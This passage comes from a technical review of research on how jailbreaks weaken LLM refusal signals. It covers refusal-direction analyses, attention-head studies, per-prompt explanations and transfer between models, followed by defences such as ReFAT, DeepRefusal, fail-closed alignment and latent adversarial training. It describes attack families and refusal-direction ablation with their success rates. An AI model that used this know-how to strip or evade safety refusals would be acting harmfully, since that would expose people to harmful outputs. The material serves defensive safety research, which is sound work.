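Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, compared the effect of jailbreaks with the refusal direction. They took 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and applied four kinds of attack to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B: optimised suffixes, rewriting by another model, prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm, and a collection of jailbreaks written by people. For each attack, they kept the prompts that succeeded and averaged the shift in activations from the plain request to the jailbroken one at each layer.

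They then measured the cosine similarity between this average shift and the refusal direction with its sign reversed. A value of 1 would mean that the attack did nothing except weaken the refusal signal. In the two-number example, the refusal direction is (1, 0) and its reverse is (−1, 0). The first jailbreak's shift of (−2.6, 0.1) has a cosine similarity with the reversed direction of

2.6 / √(2.6² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.999

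The second jailbreak's shift of (−2.4, 4) has a similarity of only 0.51, although it weakens the refusal signal almost as much as the first. A low value can therefore mean either that an attack doesn't affect the refusal signal, or that it weakens the signal but also changes many other things.

Yu and colleagues found that, in all three models and for all four attacks, the shifts aligned much more closely with the reversed refusal direction than with a direction computed from random groups of prompts. The alignment appeared in all but the earliest layers. They plot the similarities without listing the values, and describe them as significantly higher than chance. Even a small similarity can meet that standard, because two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3 8B's activations, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

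The causal test is more informative. Yu and colleagues ran the successful jailbreaks again, but reset the refusal signal at each layer to its average on the original, undisguised requests:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂ + m r̂

Here m is the average score of the undisguised requests along the refusal direction. In the example, m is 4, so the jailbroken activation (1.2, 2.1) becomes (4, 2.1). The jailbreak's other changes remain. Restoring the signal lowered success rates so much that Yu and colleagues describe all four attacks as effectively disabled.

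This intervention is stricter than subtracting a jailbreak vector because it changes only one component. It also seems to have left the models usable. Llama 3's MMLU score went from 65.9 to 65.5, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, went from 7.24 to 7.07. A model that had begun to refuse everything would have done badly on MT-Bench. However, it is somewhat unclear which intervention these scores reflect, because the text describes it as restoration while the table labels it as ablation, the opposite intervention.

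Even if restoring the refusal signal reliably stopped jailbreaks, that would not prove that they succeed by weakening it. Arditi and colleagues had shown that a strong enough refusal signal can make a model refuse even a harmless question about yoga, so restoring the signal may override whatever made the jailbreak succeed instead of repairing it. The alignment of the shifts does show that the attacks weakened the signal, but Yu and colleagues analysed only successful attacks. If failed attacks weaken the signal just as much, something else must determine which ones succeed. Arditi and colleagues' comparison of working and random suffixes did include failures, but only for one suffix on one small model.

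Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that weakening the refusal direction is a general mechanism behind jailbreaks, and built a training method on it.

### Which components the attacks change

Every attention head and feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, so a common shift in it could have many sources. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) therefore examined both the activations and the components that produce them. It tested seven attack strategies on five older models: the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna 1.5, and Llama 3 8B.

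He et al. trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In Llama 2 7B, the probes were about 99% accurate from around the tenth layer on. They classified most jailbroken prompts as harmless in roughly the first ten layers, where they are least reliable. In the last ten layers, they still classified nested fiction and encrypted requests as harmless, but they now classified evolved role-play and prompts rewritten by another model as harmful. Some successful attacks produced activations that stayed close to those of harmful requests throughout, which isn't explained by the simple view that jailbreaks disguise harmful requests as harmless.

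They then looked for the components that contribute most to refusing. For each attention head, they multiplied its output c by the columns of the output matrix W for a typical refusal word and a typical word of agreement, and took the difference:

refusal score = c · W(refusal word) − c · W(agreement word)

Only a few heads scored highly. In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 promoted refusal and one in layer 26 promoted agreement. Vicuna 7B, which its developers made by fine-tuning Llama 2, had its two main heads in exactly the same positions. He and colleagues scaled each head's activity so that the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful requests and the agreement head scores 1 on harmless ones:

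| Prompt | Llama 2 7B: agreement head | Llama 2 7B: refusal head | Vicuna 7B: agreement head | Vicuna 7B: refusal head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Rewriting by another model | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Request nested in another task | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
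| Nested fiction | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Evolved role-play | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Mutated role-play templates | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Encrypted request | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In He et al.'s tests on Llama 2 7B, every attack changed the balance between refusing and agreeing, but the attacks didn't all affect the same heads. Nested fiction weakened the refusal head and strengthened the agreement head. Optimised suffixes and rewriting strengthened the agreement head but left the refusal head at full activity. Both role-play attacks weakened the refusal head and barely affected the agreement head. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that all the attacks weaken the refusal head and strengthen the agreement head.

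A defence that monitors or protects only the refusal head would therefore miss an attack that succeeds by strengthening agreement. Individual cells in the table support only limited conclusions, though. He and colleagues don't state whether the averages exclude failed attempts, and the suffix attack succeeded on only 24% of requests with Llama 2 7B. They also measured what the heads contributed without altering them, so the table does not establish that these heads caused the jailbreaks to succeed.

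Across prompts, the more the two heads changed, the more the probe tended to classify the prompt as harmless, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 in the five models. This fits the idea of a common process that shows up in both measurements. However, He and colleagues used the directions found by their probes to help choose the refusal and agreement words, so the two measurements were not fully independent and some correlation was to be expected.

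They also tracked the signals while the model wrote its answer. In one evolved role-play example, the refusal head was strongly active at first, and the model began with an apology. The activity then faded, and the model answered the request. An analysis that uses only activations from the end of the prompt, like the comparison of shifts by Yu and colleagues, would miss this kind of failure.

### A causal test with images

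Models that accept images make it easy to isolate a jailbreak's effect, because researchers can add or remove the image without changing the text. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that attaching even a blank image to harmful text raised the jailbreak success rate by 28 percentage points on one test set for LLaVA 1.5 7B, a vision-language model from 2023.

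They computed a jailbreak direction by subtracting the average activation on harmful prompts the model refused from the average on harmful prompts it answered. As in *ALTSTEER*, this largely cancels out the harmful content, although the two groups can still differ in topic. For each new prompt, they measured how far the image moved the activation along this direction. If this movement made up more than a fifth of the total shift, measured by cosine similarity, they removed it just before the model wrote its first token.

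On LLaVA, removing this component cut the success rate from 84.9% to 12.4% on one set of harmful prompts and from 81.4% to 11.7% on another. Removing an equally large component along a random direction left the rates nearly unchanged, at 84.2% and 81.7%. Removing only half of the original component lowered the rates to about 50%, so the effect grew as more of it was removed.

In the reverse test, Wei, Li and colleagues took harmful prompts that the model had refused and added the direction at a strength typical of successful jailbreaks. The model then answered 79.9% of them, compared with 1.6% for a random direction. Random vectors had much less effect here than in the text-only experiments of Ball and colleagues, where they alone stopped up to 43% of attacks. Whether a jailbreak succeeds here clearly depends on the direction, and very little on the disturbance itself.

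Removing the same direction also weakened attacks that were not used to compute it. Wei, Li and colleagues estimated the direction from 50 answered and 50 refused prompts with openly harmful text. Removing it reduced the success rates of five adversarial image attacks on LLaVA from 64–85% to 9–15%. It was less effective when the harmful content appeared only in the image, where the success rate on one test set fell from 67% to 35%. Directions computed from three different datasets were similar, with pairwise cosine similarities above 0.7.

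All these jailbreaks involve an image, and the method does not apply to text-only attacks. Wei, Li and colleagues also interpret the direction they added and removed differently from how Ball and colleagues interpret theirs. They found that harmful prompts the model answered remained clearly separate from harmless ones in its activations, and argue that the model still recognises the harm but fails to refuse. Both groups can be right that a common direction controls whether a jailbreak succeeds, even though they disagree about what it represents.

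Newer models were much less vulnerable. Qwen3-VL 8B, from 2025, answered 2.4% to 7.0% of the harmful prompts before any intervention. Removing its jailbreak direction roughly halved those rates, so the largest effects came from an older model that was already vulnerable to jailbreaks.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Averaging over a group of jailbreaks can hide differences between them. If half weaken one signal and half weaken another, the average vector contains both changes, and subtracting it may stop all of the jailbreaks. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) instead looks for the smallest change that makes one particular jailbreak fail.

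Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. It then proceeds step by step:

1. Match each token of the jailbreak to a token of the original request, repeating or skipping tokens where the lengths differ.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder to list the interpretable features along which the two activations might differ.
3. Estimate, for every token and feature, how much copying the original value would bring the model's next-token probabilities closer to those for the refused request.
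4. Make the single change with the best estimated effect.
5. Recalculate the estimates and repeat, because one change can alter the effect of the next.

The estimate for a feature with direction v multiplies two quantities:

estimated change = (gradient · v) × ((h_original − h_jailbroken) · v)

The first factor measures how sensitive the output is to that feature at that token, and the second measures how much the jailbreak changed the feature. A feature matters only if both are large. The method searches for the most negative product because the aim is to reduce the gap between the two sets of probabilities.

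Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on successful jailbreaks from a collection of 10,800 attacks produced by 35 methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight changes in the early layers on average made the model start refusing. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, from layer 36 onward. Two earlier methods, adapted for comparison, usually failed even after 20 changes. Most of LOCA's advantage came from choosing individual tokens and recalculating after every step.

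In one example, an evolved role-play prompt had got Llama to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 restored refusal: strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests, and weakening one that responds to harmless questions about writing code. The coding feature may have mattered because the role-play described a special mode for software developers. So the jailbreak worked partly through the general loss of a harm signal and partly through something specific to this prompt.

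In layer 3, the same jailbreak required five changes, which were harder to interpret. The last one strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, yet led the model to refuse. Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misread that feature.

LOCA's results do not settle whether jailbreaks share a common mechanism, though they are sometimes taken as evidence against one. Six different changes in an early layer could all strengthen the same refusal direction in later layers. The locations of the changes are compatible with this. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's request, while in the middle layers it mostly changed punctuation and the markers that come after the request, where researchers usually measure the refusal direction. To show that jailbreaks differ in mechanism, researchers would have to compare the explanations for many prompts and find that these seldom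 involve the same features, even in the middle layers.

The method also judges refusal mainly by the first token of the answer. Kumar and Ahuja checked some full answers as well and report cases where this shortcut fails. It can fail when a model apologises and then complies, as in the example from He and colleagues.

Better evidence for separate mechanisms comes from *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch and colleagues, 2025), which produced the collection of attacks that Kumar and Ahuja used. As He and colleagues summarise it, jailbreaks cause a common shift along linear safety directions, but different types of attack also trigger their own patterns. This agrees with Ball and colleagues' vectors, which overlapped by only about half to two thirds. A detector trained on some attacks could therefore learn their particular patterns and miss a new attack.

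Another objection is that many jailbreaks may not hide the harm. Kumar and Ahuja cite a 2023 finding by Zou and colleagues that a model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues point out that this result covered two types of jailbreak on a single model. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that jailbreaks generally succeed by making requests look harmless, and it fits better with a weakened refusal signal.

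The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the shared-weakness hypothesis. Many jailbreaks reduce the same signal, which refusal depends on, and restoring it usually stops them. They reduce it in different ways, and some seem to work by strengthening the model's tendency to agree. A defence that acts on this signal should stop more attacks than one that recognises particular prompts, but there is no reason to expect it to stop all of them.

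### From one model to another

The experiments above provide mixed evidence on whether a weakness found in one model exists in others. In the study by Ball and colleagues, the success rates of some attacks varied widely across models. One role-play jailbreak succeeded on 88% of requests with Qwen but only 28% with MPT, while asking for a poem succeeded on 30% with Qwen and 63% with MPT. The Llama models resisted most of the selected jailbreaks.

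The internal results also differed. Removing the harmfulness component made jailbreak vectors much less effective in six models but hardly changed their effectiveness in MPT. Jailbreaks of MPT shared a mechanism, but apparently not the one that mattered in Vicuna.

Even closely related models can respond differently to the same kinds of attack. He et al. found the main refusal head in the same position in Llama 2 7B and its fine-tuned derivative, Vicuna 7B. In Llama 2, encrypted requests reduced the head's activity to 0.48 and mutated role-play templates reduced it to 0.28, while in Vicuna it stayed at 1.00 under both attacks. This comparison is only suggestive because some of the attacks tailor their prompts to the model.

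*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2026) studied how jailbreaks transfer between models, using 20 open-weight models and 33 attacks. Jailbreaks were more likely to transfer between two models if the models had similar activations on harmless prompts. They also transferred more often if they worked strongly on the first model. But similar models often share a developer or training data, so the correlation alone could not show that similar activations cause transfer.

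To test why jailbreaks transfer between models, Angell and colleagues used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. They trained only on harmless prompts, so the model saw no jailbreaks or refusals to copy. The two models' activations became more alike, and jailbreaks transferred between them more often. This suggests that some shared weaknesses come from how models represent language in general, not just from similar safety training. Role-play personas transferred much more often than ciphers, which may depend on skills that one model has and another lacks.

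*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared models whose training differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance events such as the order of the training examples. Even these models broke on different jailbreaks. Their developer, design and data were the same, so none of those can explain the difference.

The two findings are compatible because they address different questions. Angell and colleagues study what makes transfer more likely, while the comparison of seeds measures how much variation is left when nearly everything is equal. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 jailbreaks and each fails on 30. If their failures were unrelated, they would share about 9. If they share 20 instead, a jailbreak that works on one model has a 67% chance of working on the other, compared with 30% for a jailbreak chosen at random. Transfer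 is strong in this example, but a third of each model's failures do not occur in the other.

Models can also respond differently to a jailbreak even when the same mechanism is involved. In the two-number example, suppose two models refuse whenever the first number is above 2. A jailbreak lowers it to 1.9 in one model and 2.1 in the other. The first model answers and the second refuses, although the attack affected both in almost the same way. Small differences between training runs could decide many such borderline cases. Researchers could check this by measuring the refusal signal in each run and restoring it where the jailbreak succeeded. If this brought back refusals equally well in every run, the models would probably share a mechanism and differ mainly in how close each prompt came to the threshold.

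A developer can reuse the method for finding a refusal direction, but should recompute the direction for each model and check that it still controls refusal. If a developer trains one ordinary model and one hardened model, and the hardened one resists a few more jailbreaks, the difference may be no larger than the difference between two ordinary models trained with different seeds.

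## Training a model to refuse without its refusal signal

Yu and colleagues built on their analysis of jailbreaks to develop refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which weakens the refusal signal during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. ReFAT made three older models harder to jailbreak, but another group later could not reliably reproduce its results. Its successors choose and remove the signal differently.

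### The training procedure

ReFAT fine-tunes an existing chat model on two kinds of data. The refusal data are 5,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. The utility data are 5,000 harmless requests with helpful answers, which keep the model useful. Yu and colleagues also added 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous, from a test set called XSTest, to limit over-refusal. Training then repeats these steps:

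1. Draw a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones.
2. At every fourth step, recompute the refusal direction in each layer by difference of means, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests.
3. With probability p, remove the direction from the activations on the harmful requests. Otherwise, leave them alone.
4. Measure how unlikely the model finds the refusals to the harmful requests and the helpful answers to the harmless ones.
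5. Adjust the weights to make both more likely.

Recomputing matters because each update changes the activations, and a direction from the start of training may no longer control refusal by the end. In symbols, with E for the average over the training data, the loss is

L = −p · E[log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed)] − (1 − p) · E[log P(refusal | harmful request)] − E[log P(answer | harmless request)]

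If the model assigns a refusal a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.05 with the direction removed, the negative logarithms are about 0.1 and 3.0. With p = 0.5, nearly all of the loss on this request then comes from the runs with the direction removed. To reduce that loss, the model has to base its refusal on other signs of harm in its activations.

Yu and colleagues tried four values of p and chose 0.5, which gave the best balance between resisting jailbreaks and refusing undisguised requests. During training, they removed the direction in the last three quarters of the layers. They went through the data only once because more training made attacks more successful. When the trained model is used, they no longer remove the direction.

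### Two versions of removal

Yu and colleagues give two different formulas for removing the direction. When they use removal as an attack, they apply a projection that sets every request's score along the direction to the harmless average, b:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂ + b r̂

Their formula for the training step instead subtracts the whole difference between the harmful and harmless averages:

h′ = h − r

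In the two-number example, r is (3, 0) and b is 1. The projection moves two harmful requests that score 3 and 5 both to 1, so this score no longer distinguishes them. The subtraction moves them to 0 and 2. Their average now equals the harmless average of 1, but they still differ by 2, and the model can still use that difference.

Subtractions can also accumulate across layers, because each layer adds to a running total that carries over to the next. If neighbouring layers have similar directions, a score of 3.8 could fall to 0.8, then −2.2, then −5.2. Projection avoids this because projecting a second time along the same direction changes nothing.

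It is unclear which version Yu and colleagues ran. They write that they left the harmless average out of training to save time, which suggests that they projected to zero, since the subtraction never included that term. But they report that projecting to zero degraded performance in early experiments, possibly because harmless requests to Llama 3 8B don't score near zero. Their code would show which version they used, but Coalson and Hong (2026) report in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that ReFAT has no official implementation. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its results.

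### Results on three models

Yu and colleagues trained three models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B) and tested them on 400 harmful requests. They used GCG, which optimises a suffix added to the request; PAIR, which uses a second model to rewrite the request; a genetic algorithm; and jailbreaks written by people. They also attacked each model by removing its refusal direction. Success rates are averages over three automated judges.

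They compared ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with three kinds of adversarial training. R2D2 runs a suffix search during training, CAT disturbs the vectors that represent the input tokens, and latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs activations inside the model. The only LAT model they had was a published version of Llama 3 8B, and R2D2 ran into memory and stability problems on Gemma. MMLU and MT-Bench measure general ability, and the last column gives the share of 100 harmless XSTest requests that the model answered.

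| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Genetic algorithm | Written by people | Direction removed | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.07% | 7.13% | 53.3% | 65.9 | 7.24 | 97.2% |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.45% | 7.22% | 50.8% | 65.0 | 6.85 | 96.4% |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 1.30% | 6.27% | 43.9% | 64.4 | 6.66 | 90.2% |
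| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.77% | 7.98% | 36.5% | 65.0 | 6.94 | 96.6% |
| LAT | 9.06% | 20.7% | 0.10% | 6.27% | 45.0% | 63.8 | 6.54 | 98.0% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.85% | 5.54% | 10.4% | 65.2 | 6.98 | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% | 58.9 | 7.02 | 92.4% |
| Refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 58.2 | 6.70 | 88.4% |
| R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 44.6% | 57.2 | 6.97 | 80.0% |
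| CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% | 67.2% | 57.6 | 6.85 | 83.6% |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% | 58.2 | 6.94 | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 92.8% | 52.0 | 6.60 | 89.2% |
| Refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.90% | 44.2% | 52.4 | 6.46 | 88.4% |
| CAT | 14.9% | 14.8% | 9.10% | 9.35% | 64.4% | 50.9 | 6.50 | 87.9% |
| ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.75% | 6.54% | 9.90% | 18.8% | 52.4 | 6.53 | 88.7% |

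ReFAT's advantage is clearest against PAIR and against removal of the refusal direction, where it had the lowest attack success rate on every model. The removal result is less informative because ReFAT trains on nearly the same disturbance. PAIR was not used in training, so that result shows that the protection transfers to an attack ReFAT did not train on. LAT and CAT did better than ReFAT against GCG on Llama 3 8B, and on Gemma, ReFAT did no better than refusal training against jailbreaks written by people.

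The result against PAIR is also hard to explain if jailbreaks work only by suppressing a single refusal signal. *HARC* (2026) reports that PAIR weakens a separate harmfulness signal while making the refusal direction more active. ReFAT may still help because it finds its direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so that direction probably contains some of both signals.

General ability hardly changed, with MMLU scores falling by at most 0.7 points and MT-Bench scores by at most 0.26. The share of XSTest requests that Mistral answered fell by four percentage points, but refusal training alone caused the same drop, so removing the direction was probably not responsible. Yu and colleagues also found at most six refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions. Both XSTest and MMLU were easy tests of over-refusal, since exam questions rarely sound dangerous and the model had trained on other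 XSTest requests.

Without any jailbreak, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 7.6% of harmful requests after ReFAT, compared with 4.9% after refusal training. This may be because half of ReFAT's refusal training used altered activations, which left less training on ordinary ones. However, the other two models did no worse after ReFAT than after refusal training.

### Is it the worst case?

Adversarial training usually searches for the disturbance that does the most damage. Yu and colleagues argue that ReFAT can skip this search because removing the refusal direction approximates the worst case. To test this, they took requests that a model refused, injected a vector of length one into its activations in every layer, and measured how the balance between refusal and compliance changed. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the top when compared with 99 random vectors.

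Beating random vectors is a weak test, however. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B, even the closest of 99 random vectors will typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with the worst possible direction. If a small push has an effect roughly proportional to this similarity, a vector with a similarity of 0.1 would beat all 99 almost every time, while having only a tenth of the worst-case effect. The ranking therefore shows that the direction matters much more than a random one. To support the stronger claim, Yu and colleagues would have had to compare the direction with vectors optimised to cause as much harm as possible.

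The formulas for this test also have two sign problems. The safety score divides the log-probability of refusal by the log-probability of compliance. Both are negative, so the score falls as refusal becomes more likely. The test then adds the refusal direction, which makes models refuse, but an attacker would subtract it. As printed, the test would rank the direction highly for making the model safer. These are probably notation errors, but readers can't check this without code.

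### What it costs

ReFAT is cheap because it replaces the search with an average. A forward pass runs the model on a batch, and a backward pass computes how to change the weights. Recomputing the direction takes 64 requests, or two batches of 32, every four steps, which adds half a forward pass per step. Yu and colleagues list these costs for each weight update:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
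|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | 1.5 | 1 |
| CAT and LAT | 11 | 11 |
| R2D2 | 2,566 | 6 |

The reported 1,700-fold saving in total passes for ReFAT over R2D2 matches the ratio for forward passes alone (2,566 / 1.5 ≈ 1,711). Counting forward and backward passes together gives 2,572 / 2.5, or about 1,030. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, which would lower the ratio to roughly 740. The saving is very large by any of these measures. ReFAT also needs only about a ninth of the computation of CAT and LAT, which are stronger competitors on robustness.

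### Prompts that still worked

Yu and colleagues looked at GCG suffixes that still defeated the ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B. The suffixes often made the model respond in another language or in very colloquial English. In one example, the model apologised in Italian and then supplied the attack code.

Yu and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the requests used to compute the direction, because the harmless ones were ordinary English instructions. The direction is a difference of means, so it captures only how harm appears in that sample. If harm in Italian or in slang appears along a somewhat different direction, ReFAT never removes that direction and the model can keep relying on it. They recommend a more varied sample.

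That may not be enough, because the model also has to practise refusing in those languages and styles. A better direction won't help if all the harmful training requests are in standard English. The examples don't show whether the failures come from the direction or from the training requests. One way to find out would be to vary the sample used to compute the direction while keeping the training requests fixed, then do the reverse. Yu and colleagues also don't report how often such failures occurred.

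### Removing a fixed direction at random places

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a successor called DeepRefusal. It computes one refusal direction before training, using the selection tests of Arditi and colleagues, and keeps it throughout. During training, it removes the direction at random layers and tokens:

h′ = h − Q · M · (r̂ · h) r̂

For each layer, Q is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and M is drawn the same way for each token. The refusal signal is removed where both are 1, which is about a quarter of the layer-token combinations when p = 0.5. Training therefore exposes the model to many partial failures of the signal, including some that begin midway through an answer. DeepRefusal also trains the model to refuse after the first words of a harmful answer, so the removal may not account for all of the improvement.

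Xie and colleagues varied p on Llama 3 8B while keeping the rest of the method:

| p | GCG success | Success after removing the model's own refusal direction | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 34.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 22.0% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

This is good evidence that removal itself causes much of the protection. But at p = 1, where the signal is always missing, the model refused half of a set of harmless requests chosen because models tend to refuse them. Without the signal, the model probably learns to react to alarming words and topics, which these requests share with harmful ones.

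Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, but found that the recomputed direction was unstable and often failed to control refusal. Removing the refusal direction from the resulting model succeeded on 75.8% of requests, compared with 0.2% for the model trained with a fixed direction. Supplying the first words of the answer succeeded on 76.2%, close to the 83.7% for a version trained without harmful openings, so the recomputed variant may have lacked that training too. That can't explain why removal worked, because removal never succeeded against the version trained without harmful openings.

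The variant used DeepRefusal's data and settings, so this comparison does not replicate ReFAT. Still, 75.8% is far above the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues reported for the same base model. Part of the gap may be due to a weaker attack in their test. Removing the direction from the original Llama 3 8B succeeded on 53.3% of requests there, but on 92.5% in Xie and colleagues' test and 92.0% in Coalson and Hong's, though the requests and judges also differed.

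DeepRefusal still has weaknesses. Disguising requests as programming tasks worked 73.5% of the time on Mistral 7B, and removing the refusal direction worked 36.9% of the time on Llama 2 7B. Llama 3 8B's MT-Bench score also fell from 6.89 to 5.94. DeepRefusal did better against attacks in other languages, with success rates on Llama 3 8B falling from 20–29% to below 1% across Tamil, French, Marathi, Malayalam and Chinese, without any language-specific changes. However, Xie and colleagues did not test ordinary refusal training on these prompts, so removing the direction may not have caused the improvement. They also did not test suffixes that push the model into another language.

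Coalson and Hong later tested DeepRefusal on five models and confirmed that it resists jailbreaks, with an average success rate of 3.3% across six attacks. It was less resistant to removal of the refusal direction. On Llama 3 8B, removing the difference-of-means direction succeeded on 16.0% of requests, and removing an optimised direction succeeded on 37.5%. Over-refusal was also severe on some models. Gemma 2 2B answered 98% of harmless XSTest requests before DeepRefusal and 34% after it. Coalson and Hong were promoting a competing method and used only 50 XSTest prompts, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

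### Removing every direction found so far

To stop a model from simply switching to another refusal direction, fail-closed alignment, the method of Coalson and Hong, removes that one as well. Each round finds a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the optimiser of Wollschläger and colleagues, and adds it to a list. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests with every direction on the list removed:

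h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions. On harmless requests, the method removes nothing and penalises the model for departing from its original predictions. Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds and kept the version that best resisted attacks on a separate set of requests.

Jailbreaks succeeded against the five fail-closed models an average of 1.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% for LAT, a difference that could be due to chance. The fail-closed models had a clearer advantage in over-refusal, answering an average of 80% of the XSTest requests, compared with 61% for LAT, 60% for DeepRefusal and 92% for the original models. On the newer Granite 4.1 8B, slightly fewer jailbreaks succeeded against DeepRefusal (0.7%) than against the fail-closed version (1.9%), but DeepRefusal answered only 38% of the XSTest requests, while the fail-closed version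 answered all of them.

To test whether the directions backed each other up, Coalson and Hong removed them from Llama 3 8B one after another. With all ten gone, harmful requests still succeeded only 1% of the time, compared with 97% in a model whose training had removed only the latest direction each round. Jailbreaks weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58%, but no attack disabled all of them. The last five were barely active on any prompt, so later rounds may have produced a kind of refusal that a single direction doesn't capture.

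However, when Coalson and Hong optimised a new direction against the finished model, attacks that removed it succeeded on 17% of requests. An attacker could therefore use directions other than the ten already known.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) also supports training on several disturbances. A set of 64 dissimilar directions protected a model about as well as a much larger set, and both worked better than one targeted disturbance per round, so variety seems to matter more than number. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that LAT concentrates the refusal signal in a more precise direction. This made the model more vulnerable than models trained in two other ways when an attacker removed the model's own refusal direction. Disturbing a model's activations during training therefore doesn't automatically spread refusal over more directions.

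The data may be part of the cause. The varied openings that Labunets tested on a small model seem to help because refusals that all begin alike push the weights in similar directions. A developer could combine varied openings with any of these methods, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Fail-closed training did little to protect Llama 3 8B when the attacker wrote the beginning of the answer. These attacks still succeeded on 83.5% to 87.5% of requests, compared with at most 5.5% on both Gemma models and Qwen 2.5 14B. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models need explicit training against this attack. They did not test models trained to reason before answering, and they caution that the method may not carry over directly to such models, which may refuse by a different mechanism.

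## Training against disturbed internal states, and diverting harmful ones

ReFAT and its successors begin by finding a direction that controls refusal, so they protect a model only against the failures that this search reveals. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead uses an optimiser to search for any change to the activations that makes the model comply, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. Circuit breakers also work without finding a refusal direction. They start from harmful answers and train the model so that it can no longer stay in the internal states that produce them.

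### The search and the repair

Researchers first used LAT on image classifiers. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) applied it to failures that developers have not yet discovered. A developer can search for such a failure in the activations without first finding an input that causes it. Activations are also easier to search than text because they are continuous, so a gradient shows which way to move them.

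Casper and colleagues split the model into two parts. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations at a chosen layer, and the second part, g, turns those activations into an output. With y for the correct output, L for a loss that grows as the output gets worse, θ for the weights and δ for the disturbance, the objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

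The inner maximum finds the disturbance of length at most ε that does the most damage with the current weights. The outer minimum changes the weights so that even this disturbance does little damage. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but adds the disturbance to the input x.

In this version the search only moves the model away from the correct output. On a harmful request, it could succeed by making the model write nonsense. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a target. Each harmful request x comes with a refusal c and a harmful answer r, and the search minimises

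L_attack = −log P(r | x, δ) − log(1 − P(c | x, δ))

The first term makes the harmful answer likely and the second makes the refusal unlikely. One pass of training then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of harmful requests with their refusals and harmful answers.
2. Add a disturbance to the residual stream at four layers (8, 16, 24 and 30 in Llama 2 7B), but only at the tokens of the request.
3. Compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the disturbance and take a step that lowers the loss. If the disturbance in any layer is now longer than ε, shrink it back to ε. Repeat this step several times.
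4. Hold the disturbance fixed and update the weights to make the refusal likely and the harmful answer unlikely.
5. On harmless requests, with no disturbance, train the model to keep answering helpfully.
6. Discard the disturbance and start again with a new batch.

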